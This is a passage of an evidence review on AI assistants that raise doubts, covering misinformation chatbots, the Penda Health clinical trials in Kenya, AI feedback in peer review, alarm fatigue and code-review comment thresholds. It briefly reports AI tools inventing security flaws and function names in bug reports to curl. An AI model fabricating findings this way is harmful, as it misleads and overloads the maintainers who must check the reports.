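Help that improves one decision might leave people less able to make later ones alone. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. A chatbot discussed each item with them and argued for the correct answer. Accuracy improved by 21% on average during these sessions. But when people judged new items alone straight after a session, their accuracy was 15.3% lower in week 4 than at the start.

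This is weaker evidence of lost skill than it sounds, because participants also judged new items alone before each conversation with the chatbot, and their accuracy on those items did not change significantly over the month. They may have been tired after the conversations, or put in less effort once they were used to help. Either way, participants did not learn to find the right answers themselves after a month of being told them.

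People may learn more from explanations that address the mistakes they are likely to make. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) compared ordinary explanations of an AI's choice with explanations of how that choice differed from the one a person would probably make. The second kind improved people's own decision-making skills more without making their decisions with the AI less accurate. An assistant that only raises doubts could similarly offer a counterhypothesis to a common misconception, but it would withhold its own choice, which the AI in this experiment explained.

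The most direct test of whether questions help took place in schools. Gousopoulos (2026), in *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?*, compared three ways of teaching 270 secondary pupils to decide how a community should respond to climate change. One group used an AI that asked for evidence, pointed out interests the pupils had overlooked and refused to decide for them. A second group investigated the same problem with similar questions printed on paper, and a third had ordinary lessons. Pupils' reasoning was tested before and after the lessons. The AI group improved most, followed by the group with printed questions.

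The result is encouraging, but a few good teachers could account for much of the difference, because Gousopoulos assigned whole classes to each method and 90 pupils make up only about four classes of ordinary size. The problem had no single right answer, so the tests graded how well pupils reasoned. Pupils who more often checked the AI's claims against the sources they were given improved more, but they may have been more motivated to begin with.

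Help can also become unnecessary as people gain experience. Between the first and last rounds of the DeepMind experiments, people's unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. In the last round, the quotations no longer improved accuracy on the hard sentences, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence score lowered it. The researchers can't tell how much people had learned from the assistant and how much from practice. Either way, a benefit measured on beginners may be gone a few months later.

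### What makes a doubt useful

The assistants that most clearly helped gave people something they didn't already have. DeepMind's participants got a relevant quotation, and Danry's got a pointer to a gap in the argument. Members of the hiring groups got some of what they needed from one another. The fading benefit in the DeepMind experiments fits this pattern, because a quotation helps people less once they are good at finding such passages themselves. An assistant for experts therefore has to find things that experts miss, which is harder than helping the crowdworkers and students who took part in most of these experiments.

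Specific doubts are easier to check, but specificity helps only if the doubt is relevant and usually true. Danry's AI was always right, and Rani and colleagues removed the news items that their chatbot had judged incorrectly. In real use, an assistant will sometimes ask specific questions based on false premises, so these experiments probably overstate how much an assistant that makes mistakes would help.

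The evidence on timing is weaker. Whenever someone sent a message in the hiring experiment, the model rated from 0 to 100 how helpful a summary, a prompt to a quiet member or an objection would be, and it intervened only if the highest rating was above 70. If another message arrived while it was writing, it discarded its own and reassessed the conversation. These rules may have kept it from interrupting useful discussion, but the experiment didn't compare it with a model that intervened on a fixed schedule.

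It is also unclear how much people gain from deciding before they see any help, the safeguard suggested for radiologists. Sabouri's and Chiang's participants decided first, while Xu's saw the model's two answers before deciding, but the experiments differed in too many other ways to show the effect of the order. To measure it, researchers would have to give the same doubt to some people before they decided and to others afterwards.

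## What happened in clinics and in peer review?

In most of the experiments, people worked for an hour or two on tasks with known answers. Tasks in real workplaces rarely have known answers, but the work goes on for months, and managers can press people to take doubts seriously. Clinics in Kenya and AI research conferences have used AI to raise doubts on a large scale.

### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

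Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there usually see a clinical officer, who has three years of training plus a supervised year of practice and often has no senior colleague to ask. In early 2025, Penda gave some of its clinical officers a new version of AI Consult, which checks the patient's record during the visit.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes software that checks a patient's record as the clinician fills it in. Each time the clinician finishes typing the patient's complaint, the clinical notes, the tests, the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model returns a colour, a reason and an action to consider. Green appears as a tick, and yellow appears as a bell that the clinician may open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the clinician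 must acknowledge before going on, but they don't have to change anything.

OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) describes a patient whose blood test showed anaemia, but whose clinician had recorded only bacterial tonsillitis. AI Consult pointed out the omission and suggested looking for a cause, such as iron deficiency. The clinician could check for anaemia by rereading one line of results, and added iron deficiency anaemia to the diagnosis. The final record lists no new tests, so the clinician may have accepted the suggested cause without investigating it.

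AI Consult therefore only partly follows the rule against settling doubts. The clinician makes every decision, but AI Consult often recommends actions, and its green tick serves as a clearance.

Penda added the tick because clinicians using an early design without one sat waiting in case a warning was still on its way. Any assistant that works while its user waits has this problem. A sign that the check has finished serves as a clearance whenever no warning comes with it, but leaving the sign out wastes time at every visit.

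Penda also considered running the check only when a patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy, which would have avoided the wait. But it found that by then, clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and felt uncomfortable taking it back.

### Fewer errors in the records

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each Nairobi clinic. For the other half, the software logged its warnings without showing them. The study covered 39,849 visits and 106 clinicians. A panel of 108 physicians, who didn't know which clinicians had the tool, rated the records of 5,666 visits.

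In the main period, which began in March, clinicians with AI Consult made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Errors in taking the patient's history fell by 32%, and errors in ordering tests by 10%. These are relative reductions. Korom and colleagues also report how many visits it took to avoid one error, which implies that physicians found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the tool, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

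They also found many errors in parts of visits that AI Consult had marked with a green tick. The table shows how often they found an error in each part of a visit, grouped by the last colour AI Consult gave that part, whether or not the clinician could see the colour.

| Part of the visit | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 14.5% | 22.7% | 33.3% |
| Tests | 30.7% | 32.5% | 29.4% |
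| Diagnosis | 20.5% | 35.3% | 46.2% |
| Treatment | 33.6% | 54.0% | 68.1% |

Errors in the diagnosis or treatment were less common with a green tick, but a third of the treatments with a green tick still had one. For tests, the colour had no detectable relationship to errors. The tick looks the same for diagnoses, treatments and tests, so a clinician can't tell from the screen how far to trust it. But some of these errors may be differences of opinion, because when two physicians rated the same treatment, their scores were more than a point apart on a five-point scale in about a third of cases.

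At first, clinicians did not act on the warnings. In the first month, 35–40% of visits ended with a red alert unresolved, about the same share as for clinicians who couldn't see the alerts. One reason was that the software had slowed down as more people used it, so Penda cut the average response time to under three seconds. According to OpenAI, many clinicians also didn't realise how much the red alerts mattered.

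Penda then began a campaign in which respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool and coached others, and managers told each clinician how their share of unresolved red alerts compared with everyone else's. That share fell to about 20% of visits in the group with the tool and stayed near 40% in the other group. In the first month, treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be chance. In the main period, they were 13% lower. The study therefore measured the combined effect of the software and the campaign.

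The campaign also made each dismissed alert count against the clinician in a comparison with their colleagues, though clinicians could still dismiss any alert. This helps if they are ignoring correct alerts out of habit, but it also gives them a reason to comply with incorrect ones.

Clinicians with the tool also began to avoid alerts. The share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%, with no similar fall in the other group. Korom and colleagues conclude that the clinicians were learning from the tool, but they may partly have been learning what to write. By the end, their notes typically ran to 600 characters, compared with 490 in the other group. The physicians judged only the written record, so they couldn't tell a clinician who listened to a patient's chest and didn't mention it from one who never listened. Better notes could therefore make the same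 care look better. They are less likely to explain why clinicians with the tool prescribed the wrong medicines less often, because prescriptions are recorded however thorough the notes are.

Random assignment makes the study stronger than a before-and-after comparison, but Penda ran it as a quality-improvement programme and wanted the tool to succeed. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis. Follow-up calls reached fewer than 40% of patients. Among those who answered, 3.8% of patients whose clinicians had the tool were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

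Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician without access to AI Consult. The software had logged several red alerts, but they were hidden from the clinician. An infant with low oxygen died after seeing a clinician who had access. AI Consult had recommended giving oxygen, but it's unclear whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not appear reliably in that first month. Korom and colleagues found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm. In three cases the tool missed a problem, including a medicine that is unsafe in early pregnancy.

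### Why patients did not clearly do better

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a second trial, which measured patient outcomes. It followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers, 52 of whom had AI Consult. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI had no part in its design or analysis. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with the same symptoms, unexpectedly needing emergency care, and safety problems such as a missed diagnosis. Kenyan family physicians judged each possible failure without knowing whether the clinician had used the tool.

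Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without it. But after adjustment for differences between clinics and between clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment probably matters so much because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, which means the raw totals partly reflect differences between clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585.

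In absolute terms, the estimate is 5 fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to 1 more. A large increase in common failures is therefore unlikely, but the estimate provides little evidence about rare harms. Only 14 patients with the tool and 17 without it died or went into hospital, and Agweyu and colleagues warn against treating the lack of a difference as proof of equal safety.

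Yet the records had again improved. In a sample of 2,000 visits, the odds that physicians approved of the diagnosis or the treatment plan were more than 70% higher with the tool.

This didn't show up in outcomes partly because the trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. Its designers sized it to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. If the tool prevented 15% of failures, roughly in line with the 2025 reductions in errors, the rate would fall from 2.0% to 1.7%. Detecting that drop would take about 95,000 patients under the trial's planning assumptions. If only half of all failures result from errors the tool can influence, the required number rises to nearly 400,000.

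Most errors also don't lead to a treatment failure within two weeks. In the 2025 study, physicians found a treatment error in more than half of the visits without the tool, but in the later trial only 2% of patients seen without it had a treatment failure. Many people recover from a minor infection whether or not they get the right medicine. Other errors, such as missing high blood pressure, take years to do harm.

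The benefits can be just as hard to count. WNYC's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a clinical officer, Njeri, who heard an abnormal sound in an infant's heart and said that without AI Consult she would have sent the child home. A specialist confirmed a heart defect and started treatment. Such a case may matter enormously to one family without changing the failure rate among thousands of patients over 14 days.

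Patients' own reports can even make worse care look better. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received inappropriate medicines sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate ones. Some patients apparently expected a prescription and went elsewhere when they didn't get one. A tool that discourages needless antibiotics could therefore improve care while leading more patients to visit another clinic.

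Clinicians also left much of the advice unused. Physicians reviewed 1,000 of the tool's outputs with red alerts in the trial and rated 92% mostly or entirely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The reviewers considered the clinician's choice justified in only 28% of cases. Since nearly all the advice was sound, most of the unjustified choices were probably failures to follow it fully.

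Or care may have improved less than the notes did. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it, which is not a clear difference, and the trial found no improvement in how they diagnosed or treated high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they can't rule out better care, but they are a reason not to treat the better-looking records as proof of it. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the model cost, although the researchers only decided to look at this afterwards.

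### Reviews without scores

In medicine, researchers can check whether patients recover, but there is no similar way to check whether a conference was right to accept a paper. Trials of AI in peer review therefore mostly measure what people did with the AI's comments and what they thought of them. Three large conferences used AI in quite different ways.

| Conference | What the AI criticised | Who saw the criticism | Comparison group |
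|---|---|---|---|
| AAAI-26 | The paper | Reviewers, decision-makers and authors | None |
| ICLR 2025 | The human review | The reviewer and the programme chairs | Random half of reviews |
| ICML 2026 | The paper, before submission | The authors | None |

At AAAI-26, the 22,977 AI reviews had no scores and appeared alongside at least two human reviews of each paper. The AI examined each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then checked its own draft for unsupported claims. Producing all the reviews took less than a day and cost under a dollar per paper.

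Although the reviews gave no score, senior committee members could still use them when choosing which papers went on to the second phase. Authors could reply only if their paper got that far, so a false criticism could help get a paper rejected before its authors could answer it.

Biswas and colleagues received 5,834 survey responses, about 2,000 of them about AI reviews and the rest about human reviews. Of those asked, 53.9% found the AI reviews useful and 20.2% did not. Respondents thought the AI reviews were better than human reviews at identifying technical errors, but more likely to overemphasise minor issues and to contain technical errors themselves. In written comments, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. This fits the results of *TASTE*, in which models struggled to tell which research proposals experts would prefer.

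People chose whether to respond, so those with strong opinions may be overrepresented. The conference had more than 28,000 committee members, who returned only 1,434 questionnaires about AI reviews. Authors supplied about 65% of the responses about human reviews but only 29% of those about AI reviews, so comparing the overall averages partly means comparing authors with committee members. Authors whose papers have just been rejected may also rate their human reviewers unfairly.

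Only 13.8% of the committee members who responded said the AI review had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper, while 55.6% said it hadn't. So few changes isn't necessarily a poor result, because a sound judgement should survive most criticism. But we can't tell whether the people who changed their minds were right to, because we don't know which papers deserved acceptance.

In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) describe a randomized experiment at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which selected half of about 45,000 reviews for AI feedback. The system looked for vague criticism, questions that the paper already answered and unprofessional remarks. It was not supposed to add new criticisms of the paper, and one of its models removed trivial feedback before the reviewer saw it. The feedback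 arrived about an hour after the reviewer submitted the review, and the reviewer could ignore it.

In one case, a reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's family of language models. The feedback pointed to a table in the paper with results for Llama 2. The reviewer could confirm this in seconds, and changed the question to one about Llama 3.

This system came close to raising only doubts, although it sometimes gave praise, and one message called a reviewer's question "excellent". Reviewers could also infer very little from its silence. Nearly 26,000 reviews received no feedback, most because they were in the comparison group and only about 10% because the system judged them good enough. An assistant could likewise make its silence less reassuring by deliberately skipping a random share of items, but it would miss flaws in those items.

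Of the reviewers who received feedback, 26.6% revised their reviews, versus 9.4% of the comparison group. Two researchers then compared 100 revised reviews with the originals, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revised version 89% of the time. That figure overstates the typical improvement, because Thakkar and colleagues chose reviews that had incorporated most of the suggestions. Across all the feedback, reviewers adopted fewer than one suggestion in five.

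Authors wrote replies about 6% longer to reviewers selected for feedback, and those reviewers also wrote slightly longer answers. But the feedback had no clear effect on acceptance, just as better written work did not clearly change the outcome in the clinics. The conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others. The acceptance rate is a crude measure, though, because it would stay the same if clearer reviews led the conference to accept 100 better papers in place of 100 worse ones.

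The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) offered criticism to authors instead. In January 2026, a tool built by Google commented on about 4,500 papers before the submission deadline, usually within half an hour. In *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*, Jayaram, Cohen-Addad and colleagues report that 73% of the 869 survey respondents found the feedback mostly or very helpful. Among those whose papers contained theory, 35% said the tool had found a significant gap that took more than an hour to fix. Among those with experimental results, 31% said it had prompted them to run new experiments.

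These answers describe what authors did, which is more informative than whether they liked the tool. Still, the respondents had chosen both to use the tool and to answer the survey, and Google's researchers wrote the report with the conference's organisers. There was also no comparison group, so we can't tell how many of the gaps the authors would have found without the tool.

The ICML arrangement had two advantages for an assistant that only raises doubts. The criticism went to the authors, who were best able to check it and could fix a real flaw or ignore a false alarm, and nobody who judged the paper saw the criticism. But an author who received only minor comments could have taken them as a sign that the paper was ready. If a conference later reviews the same papers with a similar model, that review may also add less than the organisers expect, because authors will already have fixed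 many of the flaws such models can find.

### Separating criticism from authority

Human reviewers usually turn their own criticism into a score, so a weak objection can count as much as a strong one. In October 2026, *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* proposed that the person or model criticising a submission should not alone decide how much the criticism counts. Someone else would check important judgements before they influenced the decision, authors and others could challenge them, and the record would show which unsupported judgements had affected the decision. The paper argues that better reviewers can't remove the uncertainty, because nobody can verify a submission's novelty or importance when the decision is due.

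The proposal illustrates this with two parallel tracks. In one, an AI writes a critique without a score, and people assess the critique and rate the paper. In the other, people write the critiques, and an AI works out what rating each one supports and looks for weak evidence or misreadings. A senior researcher sees both results and decides. The AI in the first track resembles an assistant that can only raise doubts, except that its critique also lists strengths. The AI in the second track openly breaks the rule by giving ratings.

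A pilot study tried both tracks on one paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025. The original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8, on a scale where 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 just above. Four other people then used a single AI critique to help them score it, and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6.

The closer agreement may not be an improvement, because the critique could have anchored all four people to the same view. It listed many strengths and many weaknesses, which may have pushed everyone towards the middle. If so, the conference's four ratings were not independent, and all four people could miss a serious flaw that the critique left out. The pilot used one paper and different people in each group, so its results can't show whether the closer agreement came from anchoring or chance.

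All four found the task easier than an ordinary review, but two of them never opened the paper. The expected saving in labour depends on this kind of shortcut. The proposal would replace four full human reviews with two full human reviews and two checks of an AI critique. If a review takes four hours and a check takes one, the total falls from 16 hours to 10. At AAAI-26, the AI's criticism supplemented the human reviews. Under the proposal, it would replace some of the reading, so the argument that a person given the AI's doubts does no worse than the same person alone would no longer apply.

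The AI also rated the paper from its own critique and gave it 8, a clear acceptance, while the four people had given it 5 or 6. They all used the same list of strengths and weaknesses, so they differed in how much weight they gave each point. A repeat of the pilot could give each person a separately written critique, or ask them to read and rate the paper before seeing one. If the ratings then varied more, the shared critique was probably the reason they were so close in the pilot.

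## Do people stop listening, and how many doubts are too many?

An assistant's doubts help only while people still respond to them. Penda's clinicians left many red alerts unresolved until managers pressed them to act. Since long before AI assistants, hospitals have struggled with alarm fatigue, in which people respond less to warnings after getting many of them. Hospital monitors and prescribing software also raise doubts that staff can dismiss.

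Research on alarm fatigue is extensive but uneven. In *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many did not formally define the problem. They also found 27 methods for measuring it, but 16 were questionnaires, which measure how worn down nurses feel but not which alarms they miss.

### Why people stop responding

One possible cause is habituation, in which people notice a signal less after seeing it many times, even if it is as reliable as ever. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to an on-screen alert about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. If habituation is the cause, changing how the alert looks may help.

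People may also learn how often an alarm is right and respond about that often. Suppose 20 out of 100 identical-looking alarms are true. Someone who responds to a random 20 of them will catch only about 4 of the true ones. This is a poor compromise, because if one of these alarms is worth checking, so are the other 99. More reliable alarms will help here, but a new sound or colour won't.

Or people may believe every warning but not have time for them all. A monitor can correctly report a dip in a patient's oxygen that will correct itself within seconds. Making the monitor more accurate won't reduce the number of warnings that are true but minor.

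*Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (2026) reports that intensive care devices sound about 820 alarms per adult patient per day, or one every 105 seconds, and that over 80% need no action. But most alarms aren't false. *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* cites a study in which 70.8% were valid and 15.3% were false.

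Bonafide, Localio and colleagues (2017) filmed nurses at work in a children's hospital for *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms*. Becker's Hospital Review reports that 11,745 alarms sounded in 551 hours of video, and 50 of them needed action. The nurses took a median of 10.4 minutes to respond. A nurse who hurried to every alarm would have found nothing to do about 234 times out of 235. Responding slowly may therefore have been a sensible use of time, but it is still dangerous for a child whose alarm does need action.

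### Ignoring an alert and rejecting it

Prescribing software warns doctors when two of a patient's medicines may interact badly. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) combined the available studies and estimated that clinicians override 79.8% of these warnings. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

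A high override rate doesn't prove that anyone is tired of alerts. Pharmaceutical Press describes an emergency department where only 28 of 382 alerts (7.3%) were clinically appropriate. Staff overrode more than 90%, and reviewers judged most of their responses appropriate. If 7 of 100 alerts are appropriate and doctors follow exactly those 7, the override rate is 93% and the system is working well. The rate would be the same if they followed 7 at random, but on average they would then follow less than one of the appropriate alerts.

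To tell these cases apart, researchers have to judge whether each override was justified, and they seldom do. In *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026) examined 22 systematic reviews. Only three reported how many overrides were appropriate or inappropriate, and only one defined alert fatigue measurably. They recommend looking for a large, lasting fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. In the studies that O'Sullivan and colleagues collected, the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, so overriding alerts can be sound judgement in one hospital and dangerous in another.

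Ancker and colleagues tried to separate habituation from overload in the records of 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York City. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. Clinicians who received one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient in the same year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference.

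There was no sign of habituation to six newly introduced reminders, since acceptance did not start high and then decline. These results favour overload and uninformative repeats as the explanation, at least for those reminders.

If each extra reminder causes a 30% drop in acceptance, adding reminders soon stops helping. The table assumes a clinician who accepts 30% of reminders when there is only one per visit.

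| Reminders per visit | Share accepted | Accepted per 100 visits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30 |
| 2 | 21% | 42 |
| 3 | 15% | 44 |
| 4 | 10% | 41 |
| 6 | 5% | 30 |

On these assumptions, six reminders per visit achieve no more than one does. The clinicians in the study received a median of 3.2, close to the peak. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not change how many reminders anyone received. Clinicians who receive many reminders may differ in other ways from those who receive few, so the true peak could be higher or lower.

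### Responding to alarms and relying on silence

People can trust an alarm in two ways, by acting when it sounds and by relaxing when it doesn't. In theory, the first kind of trust should depend only on how often the alarm is right when it sounds, and the second only on how often it is right when it stays silent. False alarms would then make people respond less, and misses would make them keep checking for themselves.

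*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) tested this with 32 students. Each used a joystick to keep a drifting ball on target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge showed a system failure in 40 of 80 rounds. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 normal rounds. A fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

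| Students' responses | Alarm with false alarms | Alarm with misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a failure after a true alarm | 93% | 100% |
| Reported a failure after a false alarm | 35% | No false alarms |
| Found a failure the alarm had missed | No misses | 95% |

The false alarms did harm mostly because students believed them. They did little to make students ignore true alarms, since even students with the perfect alarm responded to only 96% of its alarms. Students with the false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal rounds than students with no alarm, even though their alarm caught every failure. An aid that catches every failure can therefore leave people worse off than no aid if its doubts are hard to check.

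False alarms also made students steer the ball less accurately than students with the perfect alarm, even when no alarm was sounding, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. They didn't need to, because their alarm never missed a failure. The same distrust would have a benefit with an assistant that raises doubts about code or X-rays, because reviewers would keep checking unflagged items. But the extra checking would take time.

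The students whose alarm often failed to sound coped well, unlike the mammogram readers who missed cancers their device hadn't marked. Dixon and colleagues had told the students which kind of error to expect, and the alarm missed four failures out of five, so the students were often reminded not to trust it. Alberdi's readers didn't know that their device was failing more than usual. A code reviewer whose assistant misses one flaw in ten is probably in a position more like that of the mammogram readers.

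### When "cry wolf" doesn't happen

Air traffic controllers get alerts when two aircraft may soon fly too close together. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 of these alerts and found that 47% were false. Yet controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to ignore true ones or respond late. They often acted before the alert sounded.

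This suggests that the controllers were already watching the aircraft and could judge an alert quickly. A programmer would find it harder to judge a flag about unfamiliar code, because the flag may be the first sign of trouble and may take half an hour to check. The controllers' alerts also warned of possible collisions, which are obviously serious.

People sometimes reject warnings for reasons other than fatigue. In a 2025 experiment by Loconte and colleagues, people who rejected an AI's confident accusations of lying judged only ten stories each, so they had little time to tire of the accusations. They rejected them partly because they overestimated their own ability to spot lies, though participants followed an AI that was right 89% of the time more than one that was right 54% of the time.

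The remedy therefore depends on why people dismiss a doubt. Fewer warnings may help a clinician who gets six per visit, but they won't persuade someone who thinks their own judgement is better. Sounding more certain may not persuade that person either, since it had the opposite effect in this experiment.

### When is a comment worth making?

OpenAI faced these problems when it trained an AI code reviewer as part of Codex, its system for writing software. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, argue that people bypass a slow or noisy safeguard even if it is technically good. They chose to let the reviewer miss somewhat more problems so that more of its comments would be worth reading.

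Their rule compares the expected benefit of a comment with its expected cost:

expected net benefit = p × S − V − (1 − p) × F

Here p is the chance that the comment is right, S is what a correct comment saves, V is the cost of checking it, and F is the additional damage if it is a false alarm. A comment is worth making if the result is above zero. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives p × (S + F) > V + F, so the condition is:

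p > (V + F) ÷ (S + F)

Suppose a caught bug saves 120 minutes, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm costs 10 more because it breaks the programmer's concentration. The threshold is then 15 ÷ 130, or about 11.5%. The assistant should speak up even when it is probably wrong, as long as it is right more than about one time in nine. The threshold changes a great deal with the stakes and the effort of checking:

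| Saved if the comment is right | Time to check it | Extra cost of a false alarm | Chance of being right needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 2.5% |
| 120 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 11.5% |
| 120 minutes | 30 minutes | 10 minutes | 31% |
| 20 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 50% |
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 100% |

In the last row, even a comment that is certainly right has zero net benefit. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a typo in a comment in a personal research notebook, which may not be worth mentioning.

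The saving should include only the time the person would otherwise have lost. If a reviewer would have found 60% of such bugs without help, a correct comment saves 48 minutes on average instead of 120, and the threshold rises to about 26%. So an assistant that mostly repeats what reviewers already notice has to be right more often.

The rule applies to each comment separately, and an average can hide comments that aren't worth making. Take the earlier example of 1,000 code changes, in which 9 of 59 flags are right. Using the original figures, the 9 true flags save 1,080 minutes, checking all 59 takes 295, and the 50 false alarms take another 500, for a net saving of 285 minutes. But suppose 20 of the flags were fairly likely to be right, and 8 of them were, while only 1 of the other 39 was. Without those 39, the assistant would flag 8 of the 10 flawed changes instead of 9, but the net saving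 would rise to 740 minutes.

That conclusion depends on how serious the ninth bug is. If it would have exposed every customer's card number, catching it would be worth far more than the 455 minutes the team saves by dropping the 39 flags. A single confidence threshold for every kind of flaw is therefore a poor idea.

### OpenAI's reviewer in use

Giving the reviewer more context and tools eased the trade-off between finding bugs and avoiding false alarms. Given only the changed lines, OpenAI's GPT-5 found many serious problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the rest of the code and the ability to run it, the model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms, and dedicated training improved the results further. In a test on bugs people had already confirmed, extra computing time mainly reduced false alarms, because even a short search found a large share of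 the serious bugs.

Within OpenAI, authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. If all of those comments were right and the rest were wrong, the average comment would be worth making as long as a correct one saved more than about 18 minutes. This assumes that checking a comment and dealing with a false alarm take the same time as before.

But the 52.7% isn't quite a measure of precision, because an author may make a harmless change to satisfy the reviewer or leave a real but minor problem alone. The figure also doesn't count bugs the reviewer missed or chose not to mention. Trębacz and colleagues report that authors acted on 53% of comments on code written by people but 46% of comments on code written entirely by Codex. The reviewer may be less accurate on Codex's code, or people may examine comments on it less carefully.

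A precise reviewer that doesn't comment on most changes brings back the problem of silence. The reviewer commented on only 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk and warn that teams could treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. They have seen fewer merged changes that later needed a bug fix, which is encouraging, though they give no figures.

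*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that fits the warning. Thirty-six people completed programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes introduced a defect. Participants readily found defects that caused a visible failure, but when the faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. Many had run general checks that could not have revealed it. In earlier interviews, one AI user said they examined a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job.

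High precision may therefore make people take a reviewer's comments more seriously, but also make them too quick to assume that no comment means no problem. Trębacz and colleagues let teams choose how much the reviewer reports, from only certain and critical problems to as many findings as possible. A team that chooses the strict setting has to know that the reviewer leaves out some doubts, or the team will read too much into a clean review.

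### Too many good reports

The software project curl shows what happens when doubts are mostly sound but too numerous. Programs use curl to transfer data over the internet, and its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that it has about thirty billion installations. Anyone can report a possible security flaw, and a small team of maintainers handles the reports.

At first, the problem was false alarms. By early 2026, fewer than one report in twenty was valid, according to a summary of Stenberg's talk *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*. People were submitting reports in which an AI had invented flaws and even function names. The project stopped paying for valid reports at the end of January. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that the rewards encouraged people too strongly to find or make up problems. Reporters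 could collect a reward if the AI was right and lost little if it was wrong, because the time wasted was mostly the maintainers'. Any sensible threshold for raising a doubt has to take the reader's time into account, whoever sends the report.

Then the quality of the reports improved and the workload grew. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg wrote that reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate and that 15–16% were confirmed vulnerabilities. Many of the others described real bugs that weren't security flaws. Maintainers of more than twenty other projects, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they were seeing the same trend. In May, Stenberg received 18 reports within 24 hours, about as many as used to arrive in two months.

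Better reports can mean more work for maintainers. Suppose a project used to get 100 reports in some period, and 5 described real vulnerabilities. If it now gets 200 and 15% are confirmed, it has 30 vulnerabilities to fix. If another 43% describe ordinary bugs, the average Stenberg gives for earlier in 2026, it also has 86 of those. A maintainer can close a false report once they have refuted it, but a real vulnerability also needs a fix, a test and a public advisory.

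The curl maintainers became overloaded without losing trust in the reports. They kept assessing them, even as the work put growing strain on the team and the rest of the project. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) described "an avalanche of high priority work" that took precedence over everything else. The team could in principle have ignored the reports, but it felt responsible for software that runs on so many devices.

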